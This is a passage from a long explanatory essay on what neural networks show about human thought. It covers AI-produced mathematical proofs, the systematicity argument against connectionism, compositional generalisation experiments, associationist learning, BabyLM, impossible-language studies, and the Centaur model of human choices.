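
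This difference comes from limits and goals. People want short explanations partly because they can't hold long ones in their heads, as Griffiths's account of human limitations would predict. Training that rewards whatever a checker accepts doesn't favor short proofs. A mathematician with a perfect memory and a thousand years to live might also write 250,000-page proofs, which would differ from her colleagues' proofs in style but use the same logic.

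A sceptic could object that a network may satisfy a standard without holding it. Lean shows that the finished proof is valid, but not that validity guided the network's search. The network may have relied on hunches that nobody could put into words, with the checker rejecting the bad ones. That is quite possible, and it also describes much of human mathematics. To learn how a network searches, researchers would want to see its failures, but these are mostly unavailable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a release of 6 October in which OpenAI published results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. Only ten came with the prompt and a summary of the model's attempts.

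### Old tricks and new constructions

The results give some idea of how unfamiliar the reasoning behind them is. AI systems do not seem to specialise in counterexamples, though one might expect them to if they succeeded mainly by searching through enormous numbers of cases, since a single object is enough to refute a general claim. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tested this idea on the open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted almost the same share in the OpenAI release, 78 of 372 (21%).

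These figures count against the idea that machines succeed by brute search, but they measure only the kind of result a system gets, not its method. Two mathematicians could both prove a general theorem by completely different methods. A counterexample can also contain a real idea. In May 2026 OpenAI published one that refuted a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Within a week, according to The Decoder, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, so they evidently understood it.

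Some of the October proofs reuse methods that their human inventors recognised. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative, but also repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. The model reused his trick in the same way. The proof of one of the most celebrated results in the release, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, also builds on existing methods. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two such methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

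The best case for unfamiliar reasoning is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof depends on a new code, meaning a way of writing information redundantly so that a few random checks can detect errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, knew the codes that people had tried. This one was built up recursively and differed from the two usual ones. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first reactions, in which she called it "some alien craziness". She still suspects that there is a proof using a more natural code.

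Her complaints were partly about the writing. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She said it had irrelevant citations and didn't explain how it got around earlier impossibility results. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for one key claim, it had to piece the answer together from all over the paper. Bad exposition can make an ordinary idea look alien, so her first impression may fade once someone has rewritten the proof. If it doesn't, the proof will have reached an undisputed theorem by unfamiliar reasoning. She was texting on the night of the release, when it was too early to tell whether her impression would last.

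### Good proofs, weak judgement

The ability to prove famous conjectures does not seem to make models excellent researchers in general. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models scored 65% on average in the first round. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

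Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI training tools, noticed something similar when it let agents compete to train a network faster. In its earlier experiments, the agents struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they paid too much attention to what others had already submitted.

A likely reason for the contrast is that mathematical results can be checked. A model can try a hundred approaches to a theorem and lose only computing time on the 99 that fail, because Lean or a careful reader will reject them. Research planning has no similar check to reject dull questions. OpenAI's model also worked on problems that people had already chosen, so its success is little evidence of whether it can tell which problems are worth solving. Models can still produce new ideas. In August, after Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis with little more than encouragement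 from its users, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that the result seemed to supply the new idea the problem needed, according to TechSpot.

Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to human work that its staff considered better. This alone doesn't show that the models have a different standard for good research, since people also overrate their own work, and nobody concludes that each of them has a separate rationality. Showing that would require evidence that the models' preferences lead to better results in a way that Epoch's staff failed to foresee, for instance because the findings the models rank highest are better at predicting later experiments. AlphaZero's queen move passed a test of that kind, since it kept an advantage that the obvious capture would have lost.

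## Do neural networks show that thought can do without symbols?

When Claude writes a proof in Lean, it produces long strings of symbols combined according to strict rules. The network itself consists of units and weights, and nobody programmed the rules of Lean into it. In the 1980s many cognitive scientists thought that such a system could never explain human thought, because they believed thinking consists of combining symbols. If they were right, a network might predict what people do, but it couldn't show how they do it unless it implemented a symbol system.

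In this debate, a symbol is a part of a representation that stays the same wherever it occurs, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in mental symbols that combine by rules into something like sentences, though not sentences of any spoken language.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), contrast knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this link between abilities systematicity, and they think it holds for thought as well as speech, so that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can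 also think that the girl loves John. They also think that an animal you can train to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can probably be trained to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, which the mind combines by rules that apply to any part of the right kind.
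3. A neural network either lacks representations of this kind or has them.
4. If it lacks them, it cannot explain why thought is systematic.
5. If it has them, it is a language of thought made out of units and weights, and not an alternative to one.

*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents the last three lines as a dilemma for anyone who offers networks as a rival theory of the mind.

The explanation in premise 2 is that thoughts have parts. If "John", "loves" and "the girl" are parts of a thought, a mind that can put them together in one order already has everything it needs to put them together in the other. If thoughts had no parts, the fact that a mind could think one would be no reason to expect it to be able to think the other, just as knowing the word "rabbit" doesn't give you the word "tree".

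Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was that a network need not behave systematically, though they never denied that it could. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences: "a likes a", "a likes b", "b likes a", and "b likes b". A network could store the four sentences as a list and use them perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than only three.

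Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have pointed out that a programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the programmer would need an extra rule to create this gap, and that without one, a symbolic system is systematic by default. Their reply is fair, but it makes premise 2 less secure, because something other than symbols might also prevent such gaps. For example, anyone who can steer a bicycle to the left can steer it to the right because learning to balance requires practising both, not because the two turns share symbols.

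### Ways out of the dilemma

Some critics deny that people are so systematic. People judge arguments of the same form differently depending on their content (the content effect), and most need years of schooling to become reliable at algebra or formal logic. But a lapse doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Few people can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" at first hearing. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, since people have no trouble with the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also adds clause after clause. *Systematicity* also reports psychological evidence that people generalise purely from structure, to a degree that two common types of network did not match.

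Other critics accept that networks implement symbols but argue that networks are still interesting. Biologists knew the rules of inheritance long before they knew that genes are made of DNA, and the discovery explained things that the rules could not, such as how mutations arise. Similarly, a network that implemented a language of thought could explain how people acquire it, why brain damage often weakens an ability gradually instead of destroying it, and where the rules fail.

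It is also hard to tell where implementation ends. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a method for storing structured thoughts as lists of numbers. In a very small version, John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). To represent "John loves Mary", the network adds each of the beloved's numbers to the lover's, and also subtracts it:

1 + 3 = 4, 1 − 3 = −2, 2 + 1 = 3, 2 − 1 = 1

"John loves Mary" is therefore (4, −2, 3, 1), while "Mary loves John" is (4, 2, 3, −1). Neither list contains John's numbers next to each other, but half the sum of each pair gives the lover and half the difference gives the beloved. In the first list, (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, which are John's numbers.

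The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed an influential test by which this is not a language of thought. Writing "John loves Mary" includes writing "John", but the network has no separate John in its list. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum agree in *The Best Game in Town* that such a scheme is not a classical symbol system, because the original elements lose their identity. The scheme is still systematic, since the same sums work for any two people. If van Gelder's test is right, the method therefore escapes the dilemma, although Smolensky had to design the structure himself. A more ambitious reply would show that an ordinary network can become systematic through training.

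### Networks that could not jump twice

The early results were poor. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, done four times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network, the type that read text one word at a time and dominated language processing before transformers.

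| What the test required | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| New commands chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences of actions than in training | 20.8% |
| Combining "turn left", which training presented only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combining "jump", which training presented only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but almost none of this carried over to "jump". They did better with "turn left" because they had practised left turns in sequences through other commands, such as "walk left". They still made odd mistakes. One network, for example, could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

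Accuracy on "jump" rose to 88.4% when training included 32 different commands that combined it with other words. So the networks could learn the pattern, but only gradually and separately for each verb, whereas someone who knows what "twice" means can understand "jump twice" as soon as they learn "jump".

### Practice with made-up languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They gave a small transformer 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated language. In every task, the network received some instructions with their meanings and had to interpret new ones. This is meta-learning, in which a system practises learning. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the network had to work out each new language from the examples provided.

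The researchers tested the network and 25 people on a language in which "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words work as operations:

- "fep" repeats the circle before it three times.
- "blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it.
- "kiki" reverses the order of whatever stands on either side of it.

In the instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the first three words give green, red, green. "Kiki" then puts the meaning of "lug", blue, in front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

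People answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs made no mistakes. With the same approach, the error rate on new combinations of "jump" fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a transformer of the same type without this practice. The difference in results therefore came from the training rather than the network's design.

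The network's resemblance to people is less impressive. It made some typically human errors, such as giving one circle for every word, but Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training, in roughly human proportions. A symbolic model that started with the correct rules and the same human biases predicted people's answers about equally well. The network had a clear advantage only in a second experiment, where people guessed what made-up instructions meant without seeing any examples. For that experiment, it had trained on other participants' guesses.

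Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the most systematic version of the network on 100 new instructions in the same language, with every possible assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 instructions and always wrong on 25. When the network had been shown the meaning of "zup" only with the word on its own, it could interpret "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but it often failed when "dax" replaced the first "zup". On the changed instruction, it was right 62% of the time if "zup" meant green and 16% if it meant yellow, although the choice of colour should make no difference.

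It also could not learn a word meaning "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". Its training had included only operations that produce between two and eight circles. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any operation of length four, they could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training had included lengths three and five.

Nobody has given people these new instructions, so the comparison is incomplete. But it would be very surprising if someone who could repeat a circle three times and five times could not repeat it four times. Lake and Baroni had themselves warned that the network does not generalise in ways it hasn't practised, and it failed every command that required longer sequences than those in training. The 2023 experiment shows that practice can produce much of the behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but not that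 the network learned a rule for repeating things any number of times, as someone who understands "repeat" has.

### What makes an object "wudsy"?

Large language models are not specially trained on made-up languages, so they are a better test of what general training can do. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave ten of them a task that other researchers had given people in 2016. In each round, the learner sees a few objects, such as a large blue triangle and a small green circle, decides which are "wudsy", and then gets the correct answers. One of 112 possible rules determines those answers. Some rules concern only an object's own features, such as "blue or small", and others also depend on the rest of the set, such as "the same colour as another object".

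These are the accuracies on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had the most evidence:

| | Rules about the object alone | Rules that also depend on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |

GPT-4 seemed to reach its answers differently from a model that searches through combinations of logical symbols, which had been the best account of how people do this task. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its rule, it tended to string features together. For "circle or blue" it gave a clumsy equivalent, "blue or (yellow or green circle)". For "the same colour as another object" it listed particular shapes and sizes that fitted only 39% of the earlier answers. GPT-4's labels matched its stated rules about 96% of the time, but it stated each rule before labelling the objects, so the statement may have guided the labels, and GPT-4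 might use a different method when nobody asks for a rule.

The researchers also trained Gemma further on people's answers and had it predict how many people would call each object wudsy. On new sequences of objects, its predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in human answers, more than the symbolic model's did. Training it on the correct answers made it more accurate at the task but reduced this figure to 57.6%, so it did not match people simply by getting the answers right. The improvement also carried over to 20 rules that the researchers had left out of training, but hardly at all to rules about which colour was in the majority. This suggests that Gemma had learned something about how people use the logical components that the rules share, rather than just a separate trick for each rule.

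Loo and colleagues conclude that the language models are unlikely to be mere implementations of the earlier symbolic model. This is reasonable, but a network can differ from one symbolic model and still use symbols. It might combine the same "and", "or" and "not" but search through the combinations differently, and Loo and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot rule this out.

### Are the symbols in the problem or in the mind?

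Griffiths and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that results like these remove the traditional evidence for mental symbols. Psychologists inferred symbols from the way people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples, and networks now do all three to a considerable degree. Even for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. Language models can also write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training text.

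Griffiths and colleagues still keep symbols, but move them to Marr's computational level, which describes the problem and its ideal solution. A linguist may need a grammar to explain which sentences a person or network produces, even if neither uses one to produce them. Similarly, a doctor's estimates can follow Bayes' rule even if she never applies it.

They keep symbols in the explanation because the networks that behave as if they used symbols all learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Nobody could say what the networks had learned to approximate, or why they succeed, without mentioning those systems. The same kind of explanation could apply to people, who also deal with language and other symbolic systems throughout their lives.

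This account assumes that the networks have no symbols at the level of procedure, which is uncertain. Researchers have found attention heads that copy a word from earlier in a text largely regardless of which word it is, much as a rule applies to any symbol of the right type. When Lindsey's team replaced Claude's features for Texas with those for California, the rest of the computation carried on and produced Sacramento, which looks like replacing one part of a structure with another. But some of these mechanisms are fragile. One that identifies who received a drink from John stops working after small changes to the sentence. If networks succeed because they have developed their own symbols, their success will support the language of thought instead of undermining it, as Griffiths and colleagues recognise.

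Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend mental symbols on other grounds. They look for a cluster of six properties but do not require every language of thought to have all of them.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Separate parts | You can delete "square" from "a pink square object" and keep the rest, but you cannot remove the square from a picture of it and keep the pink |
| Roles independent of what fills them | John is the same John whether he loves Mary or she loves him |
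| Predicates | "Mary is tall" applies a property to a person and can be true or false |
| Logical operators | Not, and, or, if |
| Automatic inference | Moving from "A or B" and "not A" to B without deliberate effort |
| Abstract content | A symbol for a bottle of no particular shape or colour |

They find evidence for this cluster in vision, in people's quick intuitive judgements, and in the reasoning of infants and animals. They rely little on systematicity, and they allow that the mind may also contain images, associations and something like neural networks. A neural network's success at learning "jump twice" or "wudsy" therefore doesn't affect most of their argument.

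The reasoning of infants and animals is especially hard for Griffiths and colleagues to explain. If a network becomes symbol-like only after extensive training on language and code, that training cannot explain how a creature without language can reason from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Griffiths and colleagues admit that networks trained on as much experience as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. But a behavioural sign of symbols in infants is open to the same doubt as one in adults, until someone shows that a network without symbols could not produce it.

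The successes of current models are limited evidence in this dispute, because many of them come after a chain of thought, which gives the model written symbols to work with even if its units contain none. Similarly, we wouldn't infer the format of a person's thoughts from her success at multiplying with pencil and paper. Answers given immediately, like the coloured circles in Lake and Baroni's experiment, are a better test because the model can't rely on written intermediate steps.

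Networks have undermined the claim that only a mind with built-in symbols could combine ideas as flexibly as people do. They haven't shown that people lack such symbols, because people may achieve that flexibility in a different way from networks. To find out, researchers have to study people. For instance, they could test whether people who have learned an operation for three and five repetitions can immediately extend it to four and nine, as a rule would allow, or get worse the further they move from what they have practised, as the network did.

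## Do neural networks learn as people do?

Lake and Baroni's network was trained on 100,000 made-up languages before it could interpret a new one from a few examples, while the people in their experiment needed no such training. A network can therefore match people at a task without having learned it the way they did. If networks also learned as people do, they could help explain how children's thinking develops, as well as what adults can do.

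### Learning from corrections

Associationism is the view that people and animals learn by forming links between the things they experience and gradually strengthening or weakening those links. Pavlov's dogs came to expect food when they heard a bell, and a rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often. By the late 20th century, many cognitive scientists thought such processes were too weak to explain language or reasoning. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that neural networks have nearly refuted this objection.

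Rothschild focuses on supervised learning, in which training corrects a system's guesses against known answers, as when a network learns to recognise horses from their traits. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has objected that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, since squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild replies that a learner can often obtain the correct answers without a teacher. With language, the correct answer is whatever word comes next in the text.

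To train an image generator, a program adds random noise to a photograph and has the network estimate that noise. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 and the program adds 15, the network receives 135 and should answer 15. After training, the network can start from pure noise and repeatedly subtract its estimate of the noise until a new picture appears.

Games are harder because a player learns only at the end whether she has won, and the result doesn't tell her which moves were good. In a method called temporal difference learning, the network estimates the chance of winning from each position, and its later estimates are used to correct its earlier ones. If it estimates 0.5 for one position and 0.7 for the next, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the first estimate to 0.52. The last position has a known value, such as 1 for a win, so over many games the results also improve the estimates for earlier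 positions.

Rothschild thinks these successes support the associationist ideas that one learning rule can work for very different subjects and that learning consists of small corrections. The psychologist Robert Rescorla noted in 1988 that the rule for correcting weights in a simple network is almost identical to a leading theory of conditioning, which he had helped develop. Both explain why a dog that already expects food after a bell learns little about a light that later accompanies the bell. The dog already predicts the food correctly, so it has no error to correct.

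This account fits reasoning models less well. When a model earns a reward of 1 for reaching the answer 408, nobody supplies the correct next word at each step. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, much as food makes a rat press a lever more often. This is a good example of associationist learning, but it weakens the claim that supervised learning accounts for nearly everything.

Rothschild himself limits the claim in three ways. Learning by association need not produce a system that thinks by association, which is how Gottlieb and colleagues suspect language models think. A network's design matters too. Many image classifiers, for instance, process every small area of a picture the same way, so what they learn about whiskers in one corner applies everywhere else. Early associationists had nothing like this in mind. Even if children use one learning rule for everything, they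 may be born with expectations about numbers, space or other people.

He also leaves open whether AI is a good model of human learning, and asks only what would follow if it were. He acknowledges that networks train on far more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known counterpart in the brain, and fail in ways that people don't. His argument therefore supports a how-possibly explanation, namely that gradual correction can produce language and something like reasoning, at least in a suitably designed network with enough data.

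### What does a blank slate contain?

Empiricists believe that people get their concepts from experience, while nativists believe that some concepts, or learning systems specialised for particular subjects, are innate. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) argues that neural networks make a moderate empiricism more plausible. The psychologist Gary Marcus had attributed to John Locke the view that the mind starts with no knowledge, no format for representing things and almost no algorithms. Buckner replies that hardly any empiricist believed this, because a mind with no structure would learn as little from experience as a slab of rock. Locke denied that people have innate ideas, but he thought they are born with faculties such as memory.

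Buckner proposes that the mind starts with several general-purpose faculties, including perception, memory, imagination and attention, but no innate concepts. A faculty is general-purpose if it can work on many kinds of input. A memory that can store any experience qualifies, but a reflex that makes an animal shoot out its tongue only at flies does not.

Marcus objected to DeepMind's description of AlphaZero as a blank slate because its programmers had given it a search procedure and adjusted some of the network's settings to suit Go. Buckner accepts the search procedure, since it could be useful for many other problems, but is more suspicious of the settings. His distinction is reasonable but leaves much to judgement. AlphaZero's search works well in games with known rules, but it is unclear how many other problems it would have to suit before it counted as general.

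In their review of Cameron J. Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Rushing and Herrmann (2025) praise the book for bringing an old philosophical dispute closer to something experiments could settle. But they find Buckner's proposal too imprecise to yield testable predictions, and they doubt that it gives engineers much guidance. For example, Buckner draws on the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina's account of how the mind processes information in increasingly abstract stages, but engineers already build networks that way.

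David Hume held that imagination carries the mind from the idea of a bell to the idea of food, and Buckner uses image-generating networks to show how this might work. One of Weiskopf's more specific objections, in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, is that turning the concept of a bell into a picture of a bell doesn't explain why a bell makes anyone think of food. He seems right about image generators, but a simpler network provides an explanation that Hume lacked. Past pairings of bell and food have changed its weights, which determine what the bell activates now.

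His other objection is that image models are poor at combining concepts. He cites tests of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text and that several image generators have used. CLIP was right more than 92% of the time about a single object, such as a red cube, but only 31% of the time about new combinations of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and 0% of the time about new relations, such as a cube behind a cylinder. In another study, people judged that only 22% of the images made by DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, matched prompts describing how things were related.

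These tests used image models from about 2022 to 2024, so they show a weakness in those designs rather than in neural networks generally. Weiskopf's more lasting point is that engineers can keep changing a network's training data until it succeeds, but the success is poor evidence about how people learn if no child could have had the same experience.

### How much language does a child hear?

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses 100 million for about the same age. Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). Even one trillion words is 10,000 times the 100 million estimate for a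 child.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to networks. Children also see and touch many of the things people talk about, and evolution has shaped their brains, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. Part of a network's training may therefore correspond to evolution rather than to a child's learning.

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The training text includes conversations with children, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines.

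Networks trained on this much text can learn a good deal of grammar, including some constructions that look alike on the surface, but their knowledge is patchy. For example, in "What did the girl eat?", "what" stands for the thing eaten, which would normally come after the verb. Small networks partly learn this kind of link but often fail to extend it to other constructions.

Most of the progress has come from engineering. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains came from changes to the networks' design, training objectives, text preparation and training settings. Only one entry improved significantly by presenting the text in a planned order, as a teacher might. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that combining visual information with language remained a significant challenge. This is some evidence against the idea that children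 need fewer words mainly because they can see what the words refer to, although looking at captioned pictures is very different from living among people and objects. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces the latest round, which adds a track for training on several languages.

BabyLM undermines the claim that a network needs trillions of words to learn grammar. But researchers have not yet built a network that reasons like today's best language models after training on only as many words as a child encounters. The networks that reason most impressively are therefore among the least realistic models of how a child learns.

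### Can networks learn impossible languages?

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks children learn language quickly because innate constraints, which he calls universal grammar, limit the languages they consider. For example, no known language forms a negative by inserting a word after the third word of every sentence, although the rule is simple. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, the models lack something essential to human learning.

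In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by altering the English text from BabyLM and training five small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version. Some versions reordered the words, and others reversed all or part of each sentence. In another, the marker for a singular or plural verb came four words late, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

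They measured learning by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the network as uncertain as it is. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Randomly shuffled sentences were hardest, followed by sentences whose word order depended on their length. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder than English with a comparable marker, and the late verb markers made little difference to overall perplexity.

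In a closer test, the networks predicted the verb marker best when it came immediately after the verb. To find where a network stored whether a subject was singular or plural, Kallini and colleagues replaced its internal activity for a singular subject with its activity for a plural one. The networks used much the same mechanism for the natural and unnatural rules, but learned the natural rule sooner. Kallini and colleagues suggest that networks learn languages more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

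Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that any learner would struggle with the shuffled languages, because random shuffles have no order to learn and a different order for every sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They add that the networks learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. This is a strong objection to using the shuffled languages as evidence. It explains the difficulty of the late verb markers less well, because they follow a single regular rule, though counting four words makes that rule slightly more complicated.

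In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended the test to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each in six ways and trained GPT-2 networks on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but in seven of them the original was no easier to learn than a completely reversed version. Differences between real languages were also larger than those between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for instance, were harder to learn than every altered version of the other seven.

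Counting 28 out of 54 treats a near tie the same as a large difference. One alteration only swapped the first and third words of each sentence, so near ties are to be expected. The result still counts against any general preference for human languages. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ from those of Kallini and colleagues because they divided text into tokens and trained the networks differently. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) describes another GPT-2 experiment, in which reversed text led to more than twice the prediction error of normal text, though with only one network per language. Such different results for reversal suggest that training details matter a great deal.

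Model size also matters. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on the matching normal version.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Word order set by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
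| Random word order | 84% | 92% | 39% |

The larger models adapted much better to languages altered by a consistent rule. But they had already learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, so they could treat the altered sentences as English in code. An adult who learns Pig Latin has a similar advantage, and her success is little evidence that a baby could learn it as a first language.

The evidence about people is also less clear than the dispute suggests. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald to their critics, cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain processes possible and impossible languages differently. If adults can learn such rules easily, a network's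 ability to learn them doesn't by itself make it unlike people. Futrell and Mahowald think it is more useful to ask which preferences help a learner, and they think these preferences may be weaker and less specific to language than Chomsky supposed.

Comparing networks with children would be much more informative, but nobody can raise a child on reversed English. Researchers could instead teach children and networks small artificial languages and compare which rules each learns more easily.

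### Learning by acting

Text records what other people have noticed, while children can find things out for themselves. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has studied how they do this, using a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Suppose an adult always puts a red block and a blue block on the machine together, and it lights up. A child who only watches can't tell which block matters, however often she sees this, but she can find out by trying each block alone. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) argues that children still have abilities that AI lacks.

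In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues similarly argued that people learn by building models of what causes what. They discussed a network that learned Atari video games from about 924 hours of play per game, while human players practiced for about two hours. People can also apply what they have learned to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score. Buckner notes that Lake and his colleagues want to build some basic knowledge into machines, but don't insist that people are born with this knowledge rather than learning it very early.

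Language models get much of their causal knowledge second-hand. If someone has tried several blocks and written that the red one turns on a light, a model can learn this from the text. Children also learn a great deal from other people's reports. But reports don't help with a cause that nobody has discovered, and Rothschild notes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws just from observing objects that obey them.

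Newer training methods let networks learn by acting, which addresses the objection that they only observe. A reasoning model tries different solutions and gets feedback on the results, and AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing. When a model writes a program, runs it and changes one line to find the cause of an error, it is doing much the same thing as the child with the blocks.

However, a model that can act may still be bad at choosing what to find out. In the button game that Guiomar and colleagues used, every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, and reasoning at length helped only a little. This weakness may not be permanent, since developers could reward models for choosing informative tests as well as for correct answers. But the developers would still decide what counts as success, whereas a child often plays with a toy because she wants to know how it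 works.

These methods do less to answer the complaint about how much data models need. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers has already trained on far more text than any person could read, and it may need many attempts at each problem. Practice can improve its reasoning without enabling it to learn from as little experience as a child does.

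## Does predicting human behaviour make a network a model of the mind?

A network that learns very differently from a child could still make the same choices as people. Centaur, a language model trained further on records of psychology experiments, is the best-known attempt to build such a network. It predicts people's choices better than most psychological models. Its critics mostly accept this, but they doubt that we can learn much about the mind from it.

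### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights. They built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, by writing out each person's session as text. In many of these experiments, people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, as if choosing between slot machines. Each text starts with the instructions and then reports every turn, for example that you press L and get 84 points.

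Centaur learned by predicting the next token, but only the tokens that recorded a person's choice counted towards its error. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's weights fixed and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single processor.

The researchers held out 10% of the participants for testing. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and assigned each option a probability. The table shows the average log loss, where lower is better.

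| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three options, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat those models in every experiment but one.

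The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because each of the older models used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from her earlier choices. In the game with three options, the older model also kept its settings from a game with two. The older model's loss in the three-option game was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

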